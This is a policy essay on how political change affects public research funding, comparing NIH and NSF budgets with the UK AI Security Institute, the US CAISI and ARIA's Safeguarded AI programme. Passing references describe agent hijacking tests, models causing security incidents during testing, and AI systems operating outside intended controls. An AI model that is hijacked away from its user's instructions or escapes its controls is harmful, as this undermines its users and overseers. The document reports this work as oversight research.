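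NIH officials said that paying for several years of a grant upfront would free later budgets from old commitments. The AAMC also connects the change to the rush to spend the year's money before the end of September, since upfront payments can use up a budget faster. Lawmakers, worried about success rates, limited upfront funding in 2026 to the 2025 amount. The number of competitive awards then recovered to 15,680, 2% below the 2024 figure. A House bill for 2027 would remove the limit, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*.

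Early-career researchers may have avoided the worst effects, since the NIH (2026) announced in October a record number of grants supporting them. But so far the switch has done little for long projects. In 2026, 56% of the competitive research grants that the NIH funded upfront were exploratory awards, which last at most two years and cover no more than $275,000 in direct costs. Only 15% were R01s, the standard grants that usually last four or five years, though these accounted for 42% of the money.

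### After a boom

A sudden budget increase causes trouble through the same arithmetic. If the imaginary agency's budget rises by 15%, it can start 40 grants that year instead of 25. If the budget then stays level, the number of new grants drops back to 25 the next year, a fall of 38% even though the budget wasn't cut. By then universities may have built laboratories and hired people, expecting the money to keep growing.

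Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then abruptly stopped increasing it. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) warned against repeating this in other sciences. They argued that rapid increases are substantially less effective than steady, long-term ones, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, they wrote that the doubling had produced no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research and had made existing problems worse, particularly for younger researchers.

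The biochemist Jeremy Berg, who ran one of the NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, analyzed applicants' success rates in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (2026). The rates rose somewhat during the budget doubling, then fell from above 30% to 20% or less within a couple of years of its end. Applications grew fastest just after the budget stopped growing, presumably because the newly hired scientists needed grants of their own. Rising prices made things worse, and the budget's real value fell for about a decade after 2003.

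From 1990 onward, the chance of winning an NIH grant tended to be lower when the agency's budget was larger. The correlation was −0.69, or −0.49 after adjusting for inflation. The number of applicants had grown with the budget, and it did not shrink when the budget stopped growing.

This was a single episode, and nobody can observe how a slower rise would have turned out. Freeman and Van Reenen's warning still deserves attention in alignment, where funding is growing much faster than the NIH's did. Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to AI safety and related work to nearly triple from 2025 to 2026, while the NIH's budget took five years to double.

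### When the money comes late

Funding delays do damage even when researchers eventually get all the money. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, studied laboratories whose R01 grants the NIH had agreed to renew, and compared those that waited more than 30 days for the new money with those that waited less. The delayed laboratories cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the delay to a year after it, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the reduction came from payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants cut these payments less.

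*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) followed the employees by linking university payment records to tax and earnings data. Like the HHMI study, it used difference-in-differences, comparing staff of laboratories whose funding was delayed with staff of laboratories funded without a break. Among people whose laboratory had only one R01, a delay raised the chance of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%, a 40% increase.

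Funding delays increased the number of laboratory staff without jobs in the United States. About half of these additional people appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a delay.

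Every laboratory in the comparison won its renewal, so rejection by reviewers does not explain the job losses. But weaker applications may take longer to approve, and a laboratory that was starting to struggle might have lost staff anyway.

The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* suggests that the NIH could give investigators with a single R01 up to six more months of funding after the grant expires, and deduct it from any renewal. The agency would spend extra money only on projects it decided not to renew.

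Alignment groups with one large funder are more like the single-grant laboratories than the well-supported ones. Their staff may have better prospects, because AI companies are hiring people with similar skills. A funding gap might therefore push fewer of them out of research and more into companies, where they would keep doing research but could lose their independence.

### What replaces the money, and what goes missing

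Researchers who lose public money often look for private money, and the switch can change what they produce. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, linked the grants of individual researchers at 22 American universities to their patents, publications and later careers. They tracked these outcomes before and after large, temporary cuts in federal funding for a researcher's narrow field. Because the cuts were specific to small fields, a general recession or a nationwide change in university policy is unlikely to explain the results.

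Babina and her co-authors found that when federal funding fell, researchers published less and fewer people started high-tech companies, but patenting rose. The lost publications tended to be of higher quality. In an earlier version of the study, they found that private money made up for the falling federal share. Researchers with a larger federal share of funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

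Ownership of the results helps explain the patents. Companies negotiate ownership with the university and tend to get control of any intellectual property, whereas federal funding normally keeps results open, according to Columbia Business School's account of the research. A count of patents could therefore make a funding cut look harmless or even useful. In alignment, the lost publications would matter more, because outsiders need to see a safety method to find its flaws.

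The damage from a funding cut can take decades to become visible. Pierre Azoulay and three other economists tried to estimate it for medicine in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025). They ranked NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 by the scores reviewers had given the proposals, and treated the bottom 40% as grants a smaller NIH would not have made. They then searched for links between those grants and 557 drugs US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023, according to the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

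Fourteen drugs, about 2.5%, had a patent that directly acknowledged support from one of the threatened grants. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, 59.4% were linked less directly, through patents that cited at least one publication the grants had paid for. The affected drugs include the cancer treatment Gleevec and the HIV medicine Truvada.

The true loss probably lies between those figures. The larger one may overstate it, because a patent can cite a paper that the inventors hardly needed, and another funder might have paid for the same research. The smaller one leaves out drugs that depended on earlier discoveries but had no direct NIH support for their patents. The study also assumes that the agency would have dropped its worst-scored grants. When grants are paid yearly, a sudden cut would fall first on new proposals, including some that reviewers rated highly,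 while older and weaker grants continued until their terms ended.

### Does party control explain the swings?

Federal science funding has tended to be higher under Republicans, contrary to what many people assume. Furnas and colleagues studied 171 accounts that funded science and research between 1980 and 2020. After adjusting for the size of the total federal budget, they found that the average account received about $150 million a year more when Republicans controlled the House, and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference, perhaps because most spending bills need 60 of its 100 votes and therefore support from both parties.

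Defence research accounts for only part of this pattern, since the NIH also received significantly more under a Republican House or president. Furnas and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have had more competing priorities, such as education and social insurance.

The study covers 171 accounts over 40 years, but the House changed hands only four times in that period, so a few unusual years could explain much of the difference. When Furnas and colleagues added controls for things like unemployment and the budget deficit, the estimates stayed similar in size but were no longer statistically significant. They warn against reading the results as cause and effect, or as a guide to what today's Republicans will do. The study gives good reason to doubt that Republican control used to mean less money for science, but the evidence that it meant more is weaker.

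Events since 2025 also fit badly with a simple party explanation, because Republicans have disagreed so widely among themselves.

| Agency and fiscal year | What the president requested | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2026 | A cut of nearly 40% | Enacted a rise of about 1% |
| NSF, 2026 | A cut of 55% | Enacted a cut of about 3.4% |
| NIH, 2027 | A cut of $5 billion, about 11% | House bill: a slight rise. Not yet enacted |
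| NSF, 2027 | A cut of 55% | House bill: a cut of 20%. Senate bill: a rise of about 1%. Not yet enacted |

Lawmakers from both parties agreed on a 2026 NSF budget far above the president's request (Mervis, 2026, *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*). For 2027, the president asked for $3.96 billion for the NSF, House appropriators proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee proposed $8.83 billion (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). Republicans led the efforts in both chambers. The Senate drafts came out only in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to cover (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A stopgap is keeping the agencies open until December 11.

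Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Republicans Made Peace With Science*, conclude that the administration is hostile to science but the rest of the party is not. A researcher judging the risk would therefore learn little from party alone. She would need to know whether the president wants deep cuts, whether Congress will refuse them, and whether the money Congress approves will reach her.

### Who approves each grant

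Congress has largely protected research budget totals, but the administration has gained more control over which projects receive the money. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), that requires senior officials to review and approve discretionary grants and check that they fit the administration's priorities. New grants must also allow "termination for convenience", which lets the government end them without showing that the researcher did anything wrong. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) pointed out that the order also directs agencies to revise the terms of existing grants in the same way.

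The NIH changed its own procedure that November. About half of its institutes had relied mainly on paylines, which are cut-off scores from peer review, to choose which applications to fund. Institutes now weigh peer-review scores against the agency's priorities, strategic plans and budgets.

Two reasonable arguments support loosening paylines. Peer reviewers tend to mark down risky work, as Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of renewals suggests, and elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public money. But political appointees' priorities can change at every election, which makes them a poor basis for research that needs ten years. Furnas and colleagues found that the share of federal grants going to each broad field hardly changed with party control between 1952 and 2019, and thought peer review might be one reason. That stability may not last if officials can overrule reviewers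 more easily.

Upfront funding guards against a legislature that votes less money next year, but an official with the power to cancel a grant can still stop the remaining payments. When an agency sets money aside for a grant, the researcher normally draws it down over several years, and the government holds the rest. The NIH, for example, had already committed the $539 million left in its terminated grants.

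Specific wording in a spending law has worked better. In February 2025, the NIH announced that it would pay universities only 15% on top of a project's direct costs for overheads such as buildings and administration. By one estimate, most universities would have lost 15 to 20% of their annual NIH funding. For years, Congress had forbidden the NIH to change its rules on these payments, and courts have blocked the new rate, most recently on appeal in January 2026. But the ban is part of an annual spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

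In May 2026, OMB proposed a government-wide rule that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then temporarily blocked the rule in a stopgap budget, and in November the NSF dropped, at least for now, a plan to change its own grantmaking to match the proposal (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). The block expires with the stopgap on December 11. None of the proposed funding bills would renew it, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

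## How has government-funded alignment research fared as politics changed?

Government funding for alignment is too recent to have gone through anything like the NIH's doubling and decline. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023. Both countries have since changed governments and removed the word "safety" from their institute's name. The British institute later gained funding and closed a grant programme, while the American one stayed open with a different role.

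Alignment research can therefore be lost if a government closes an institute or cuts its budget. It can also be lost if the government keeps the institute and its budget but drops alignment from its work, or keeps alignment work in-house and stops funding outside researchers.

### Three prime ministers, one institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, while Sunak was hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, a government announcement about the March 2024 budget, describes the institute's goal as testing the most advanced AI systems.

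After Labour won the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's ministers left the institute alone but soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. They said their predecessors had never set the money aside. They revived the Edinburgh project a year later, but researchers who had planned around it had lost that year.

In November 2024 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would turn what is now the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body. Almost two years later it still described itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate has no legal existence apart from its department, so the institute has survived because successive ministers wanted to keep it.

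Ministers may have wanted to keep the institute because it worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing technical experts into government for less than companies would pay them, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

In February 2025 Kyle announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

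Alignment research continued after this change. That June, Geoffrey Irving, then at the institute, and his co-authors published their prover-estimator version of debate. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and has taken more interest in the institute than a new leader usually takes in one directorate.

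### A flat budget, then a windfall

The institute's first long-term budget came from the government's Spending Review of June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion set aside for a national AI plan. That October, DSIT (2025) published yearly figures of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The department considered £60 million a year enough "to maintain current operations".

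The institute's budget was cut by 9% in the first year and then held flat, so it buys less each year as prices rise. If inflation runs at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than the institute had that year. At 3% inflation, the loss is 19%. The real loss would probably be larger, because the institute competes with AI companies for staff. Public research in general was doing better, as DSIT planned to raise the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, by 13% over the same period, before inflation.

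Researchers still had reason to welcome the plan. *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), from the Campaign for Science and Engineering, points out that it was the department's first multi-year budget since 2022 and made it easier to plan ahead. But DSIT cautioned that the figures were a guide. It reserved the right to move money between years, reallocate programmes' unspent money, and "deprioritise" work that was not delivering the expected outcomes. Theoretical work that yields nothing to publish for two years could easily be deprioritised on those grounds.

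Ministers revised the plan upwards after a year. On October 24, 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, half the total it had been due to receive over four years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his first Budget four days later.

How much the money helps long projects depends on how fast the institute has to spend it. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. If it were all spent in one year, the budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million, and the institute would face a smaller version of the trouble the NIH had after its budget doubled.

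The timing of the UK's pledge suggests that events influenced it more than any research plan did. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked growing concern about AI safety to incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security problems during testing. Healey pledged the money when public finances were tight. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) put debt interest an average of £14 billion a year above the spring forecast.

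A government that raises funding by half after an alarming summer could cut it when concern fades. The next spending review could replace the institute's funding figures for the later years of the current plan before those years begin.

### The letter to the prime minister

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was highly favorable to alignment research. The directors told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They thought AI companies' increasing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer. They also believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee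 and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain.

Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also set out four principles for an international agreement that he hopes to reach in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in, which is close to a definition of alignment. The prime minister was now publicly arguing for the institute's alignment mission, almost two years after "safety" was dropped from the institute's name.

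The jobs Burnham gave the institute are more immediate. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, helping companies through independent evaluation of their models, and offering its expertise to other countries. The Treasury likewise described the £120 million as money for testing, research and technical standards. This work is valuable, but some of it needs people who might otherwise be working on a theory of learning. There is no sign yet that Burnham's requests have displaced long-horizon work, but a directorate is badly placed to refuse a prime minister in order to keep its best mathematicians on multi-year projects.

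MPs could question Burnham about the institute's advice, and anyone could read the letter a day after the directors signed it. But the institute published it so quickly because Burnham asked it to, and a prime minister who found the advice inconvenient could have kept quiet.

### One round of grants

The Alignment Project was the institute's attempt to get outsiders working on alignment, especially people from other disciplines. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. Its first backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined later, raising the total by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI contributed almost half of the increase.

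The AI Security Institute received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the quality of the team and how readily others could act on the results. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Fewer than 8% of applications won a grant, but 59% of those on the shortlist did.

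Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000, with £27 million divided among 60 projects. The longest recommended term was two years, a year shorter than an ordinary three-year grant.

Some of the winners are nonetheless working on problems that could take much longer. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca designed an optimiser that follows a known probability distribution, which could make training outcomes easier to predict. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and explore whether developers could use that predictability to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

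Two years may be long enough to find out whether the optimiser works on larger models, but will be too short to find out whether it makes powerful AI safer. A short grant can therefore pay for the first stage of long-horizon research, provided someone funds the second.

Other projects are further from ordinary computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including what an AI system should remember and forget. A funder that wanted only quick security fixes would probably not have chosen their work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It hopes to reduce the risk of deception by training the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible.

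The second round, due in the summer of 2026, did not open. The AI Security Institute announced in August that a similar programme was unlikely that year, but gave no reason.

The institute was in the first year of a four-year plan that ministers had not cut, so an overall lack of money is not an obvious explanation. But the plan did not protect the programme, because the institute's £60 million was a single line in DSIT's table, with no guarantee of a second round of grants. The 60 winners kept their awards. The loss fell on people who had not yet applied and on unsuccessful applicants who had hoped to try again, much as a budget cut at the NIH falls first on new grants.

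The institute had also offered grantees continuing help from its own alignment team. Some of that team, including Irving, have since left to found Resolution. Irving gave family reasons for his move. An institute can lose much of its ability to do alignment research if a few specialists leave at about the same time, even if alignment remains part of its mission.

### A different job in Washington

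Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in November 2023, and the Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it for 2024, about an eighth of the value of Britain's planned £60 million a year.

The institute had serious alignment expertise. Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate as an alignment method, joined as head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

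President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later. In March, NIST removed "AI safety" from the list of skills it wanted from the institute's outside research partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and would look for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, and that autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

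Parts of this work touch on alignment. In the DeepSeek evaluation, for example, CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent and make it abandon its user's instructions. But Lutnick only gave CAISI the job of finding such faults in finished models, which is much quicker than working out how to train models without them. The institution survived a hostile change of government but largely lost its original mission.

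CAISI's funding is also less secure than the British institute's. It comes through NIST, which depends on the same annual spending bill as the NSF, so CAISI is funded by the stopgap that expires on December 11.

Most American public money for outside research on AI safety has come through other agencies. In 2023 the NSF started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Private donors have rarely helped to create public programmes in this field. The first awards totalled $10.9 million, and the grants ran for several years. Applicants had to show, with mathematical or experimental evidence, how a system that learns from data could stay safe in conditions its designers had not foreseen.

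The newer programme, AI Forge, gives larger sums for less time and grew from a different political argument. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI system), controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. It argued that the armed forces cannot safely rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. The plan proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should lead the work with CAISI and the NSF, and these are the organisations behind AI Forge.

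AI Forge's awards are about $1.5 million over one year, roughly two and a half times the Alignment Project's average grant. That would pay for a lot of engineering and computing, but one year is a poor fit for a theorist who may spend all of it on a definition. In the earlier example of Manso's theory, a researcher with three years of funding should try a new method if its chance of working is better than one in seven, while a researcher with one year should try it only if the chance is better than one in three. Renewals could lengthen the horizon, but only if applicants believed that an honest failure in the first year would not count against them.

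### Did the security label protect the work?

| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Survived two changes of prime minister, one of them a change of party | Survived a change of president and party | Survived a change of prime minister within one party |
| Budget | Planned at £60 million a year, then increased by £120 million | Up to $10 million in 2024; depends on annual votes | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |
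| Alignment mission | Kept | Largely gone from the institute; other agencies fund related work | Kept |
| Grants to outsiders | 60 awards, then no second round in 2026 | One-year AI Forge awards, made by other agencies | Helps to fund Britain's Alignment Project |

Britain offers the best evidence that a security label can protect alignment research. The institute started its main alignment programme after its name changed, and its budget grew in a package that Healey presented largely as a defence against threats. Voters and ministers with no interest in machine learning theory can see why a government might want to stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer system. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the same Budget also includes £40 million for a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, a problem that alignment researchers would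 recognise as their own.

But we can't know how the institute would have fared in 2025 and 2026 under its old name. The incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have alarmed ministers whatever it was called. Canada offers a useful but weak comparison. It launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and the institute kept both its name and its interest in alignment after Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau in March 2025. Carney came from the same party as Trudeau, so the change was a milder test than Trump's election was for the American institute.

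The label has also narrowed some research. Kyle's announcement removed bias and freedom of speech from the British institute's focus, and anyone studying whose values an AI system should follow might reasonably have felt less welcome. The institute's work has still been broader than his list of threats suggests. In October 2026 its website still prominently featured a large study of how AI models persuade people, alongside work on cyberattacks.

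In America the security argument has favoured some kinds of alignment research over others. It is easier to explain to a general why he needs to know what an AI system is doing, or how to stop it, than why he should pay for a proof about idealised debaters or a theory of learning that may not exist. Interpretability and control returned to federal policy within weeks of CAISI's renaming because the Pentagon had a use for them. Research without such a customer has no similar way to return.

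In March 2024 the Conservative government promised the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, an extra £50 million over five years for work on health, the environment and sustainability, as well as defence and security. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, told the institute to put defence and national security at the centre of its work and warned that the government might review its long-term funding. The five-year promise had helped researchers plan, but it had not settled what they could spend the money on.

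## Can law shield a public funder from politics without making it unaccountable?

The Alan Turing Institute's five-year promise came from ministers, and new ministers could reinterpret it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has stronger protection, because Parliament wrote much of its independence into law. ARIA funds high-risk science, including a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. The government that proposed ARIA wanted a British version of DARPA, whose programme managers set ambitious goals and choose whom to fund.

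The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* made ARIA, unlike the AI Security Institute, a legal body separate from the Crown with its own property. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement*, which sets out how the agency and its sponsoring department work together, promises ARIA "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research. ARIA decides which programmes to run, and people with technical expertise decide which projects to fund.

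### Permission to fail

Parliament allowed ARIA to "give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. The wording permits risk without requiring it, so ARIA could lawfully spend its whole budget on safe projects. It is most useful as a defence when something goes wrong. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) predicts that ARIA will fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals and that success may take years, so an auditor could hardly treat a failed project as unexpected.

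British public bodies normally need Treasury approval for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", the last meaning likely to set an expensive precedent. ARIA's framework agreement also exempts novel or contentious research from this rule, though the agency is supposed to be as careful as other public bodies about legal and operational risks.

None of this automatically protects the researchers. ARIA can attach conditions to its grants, including repayment, and it can stop projects early. Manso's argument implies that letting a funder survive its own failures won't make researchers bolder unless the grant agreements also protect them when their projects fail.

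### What ministers can still do

When ministers introduced the ARIA bill, their department argued that high-risk research "requires patience", according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021). Parliament therefore banned ministers from dissolving the agency by order for ten years, until February 2032, though their other powers over it are wider.

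| What a minister might want to do | What the Act allows |
|---|---|
| Close ARIA | Only from 2032, after consulting the agency and winning a vote in both Houses of Parliament |
| Replace the chair | Yes, on any grounds the minister considers appropriate |
| Block or remove a chief executive | Only for reasons of national security |
| Give ARIA orders | Only for reasons of national security, but ARIA must then obey |
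| Cut its budget | Yes. There is no minimum grant, and the minister can attach conditions |
| See its records | Yes, apart from legally privileged material and some personal data |

Parliament could repeal the Act at any time, since no British Parliament can bind its successors. But a government that wanted to close ARIA early would have to pass a new law and defend it in public, which takes more time and political effort than reorganising a directorate.

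A minister can also influence ARIA more slowly, by replacing the chair. The minister appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and non-executives must form a majority of the board. The chair then appoints the chief executive and the other executive members. A determined minister could therefore change ARIA's direction through two or three appointments, without intervening in any grant decision.

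The promise that ministers will stay out of research decisions is also weaker than it looks, because it appears in the framework agreement, which creates no legal duties and comes up for review at least every three years. The Act does not limit the conditions a minister can attach to ARIA's money.

National security powers leave alignment research more open to ministerial intervention than most sciences. A minister can direct ARIA whenever it is "necessary or expedient" for national security, and officials gave the example of an order to stop certain activities or a particular partnership. The security argument that helped the AI Security Institute win funding would also make it easier to justify an order to ARIA.

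Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT, ARIA's sponsoring department, on his first day in office in July 2026, as Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reported. A former adviser to several science ministers predicted a "period of policy flux". According to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office and most science policy moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). ARIA now answers to BIST, but its legal status and ten-year protection have not changed.

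### A protected agency with an unprotected budget

Ministers have been generous to ARIA so far. In October 2025 DSIT planned to give it £1.22 billion over four years, and hoped to add more if good opportunities arose. Annual funding would rise from £220 million in 2026/27 to £300 million in each of the next two years and £400 million in 2029/30, more than double the £184 million ARIA had for 2025/26. The AI Security Institute's planned budget was flat.

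No law requires any of this. Under the Act, the minister "may" make grants, so a future government could keep ARIA and give it almost nothing. Parliament votes the money each year as part of the sponsoring department's budget, and ARIA generally loses whatever it has not drawn down by the end of the year. When ARIA published its accounts in July 2026, the government had approved its grant only for 2026/27, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

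Yet ARIA makes funding commitments that last several years. In March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514 million. It had spent £145 million on research over the previous two years, so even if all of that went towards these agreements, about £369 million had still to be paid.

Suppose ARIA pays that £369 million evenly over three years, at £123 million a year, and a new government halves the £300 million planned for 2027/28. If staff and running costs stay at their 2025/26 level of about £24 million, the remaining £126 million would just cover that year's payments on grants made by March 2026, leaving almost nothing for later grants. ARIA could free some money by stopping projects, but researchers would then lose grants for reasons unrelated to their work.

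The rule on unspent money is also awkward for a patient funder in good years. ARIA spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million it was allowed to spend in 2025/26. Its managers say they do not try to use the whole limit and would rather hold money back than fund a weak project. A private foundation could save the unspent money for a better idea the following year, but ARIA has to ask its department for it again.

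### What outsiders can find out

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask most British public bodies for their records. Ministers said the exemption would save staff time and protect Britain's competitive advantage. Answering requests would add noticeable work for an agency with 86 staff, but it could have hired a few more people to do it.

ARIA must publish an annual report, audited accounts and the names of those who receive its programme funding, unless national security prevents it. The government's auditor can examine whether the agency gets value for money and can see grant recipients' documents. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can summon its chief executive. A citizen can learn who received a grant, but has little way to find out why ARIA chose that team, whom it rejected or what its managers said to one another. DSIT could release its own documents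 about ARIA, but ARIA did not have to supply more to help DSIT answer a request.

Politicians can ask ARIA questions that the public cannot, and they have taken a close interest in where its money goes. In June, Narayan (2026) answered one such question in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, saying that more than 80% of ARIA's funding went to teams based in the UK. In September, members of the House of Lords pressed ARIA about its partnerships with American investors. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, replied that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility" (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026).

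The Act lets ARIA fund work abroad but requires it to consider the benefit to the UK. This could matter for alignment, because a proof that an AI system is safe would be as useful in France or India as in Britain, and some of the few people able to produce one live outside the UK.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years on the idea behind it. He wanted people to be able to use powerful AI for jobs like balancing an electricity grid without having to trust the AI.

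Engineers would first build a mathematical model of the grid, including the things they were unsure about. They would then define what counted as safe, for example an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would design a controller, the software that runs the grid, and produce a certificate proving that it met the limit. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, would check the certificate and block any controller without a valid one.

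This can work because checking is often easier than searching. For example, a certificate called a Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, like a height on a hillside. If the system can only move downhill, it will settle at the bottom and not run out of control. An AI system might need a long search to find such a function, but the gatekeeper only has to confirm that every step goes down. The guarantee is only as good as the engineers' model, and a grid can behave in ways the model leaves out.

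Dalrymple divided the programme into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce the controllers and certificates, and trials in real industries. For the machine learning, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five small teams to write full proposals over three and a half months. It then invited applications, due October 1, 2025, for a single £18 million grant, nearly a third of the programme's money. The winner would be a non-profit with unusually strict governance and security, because ARIA thought the resulting capabilities could be important and dangerous.

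ARIA never awarded the £18 million grant. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. The last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that companies would soon develop most of what the grant was meant to produce. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he recalled that ARIA's technology chief then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

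ARIA then dropped a planned second round of industrial trials and moved the focus to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. In May 2026, Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million would go to the tools. She also gave a political reason for the change, saying that countries had become less likely to agree in time to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot easily break.

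### Was this a good use of freedom?

Stopping the grant was probably right. General-purpose models were improving so fast that a new non-profit would have struggled to keep up with them, let alone produce something they lacked. By May 2026 Ammann could cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt 16,000 lines of software that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A funder tied to the 2024 plan might have spent £18 million on a specialised system that was out of date before it was finished.

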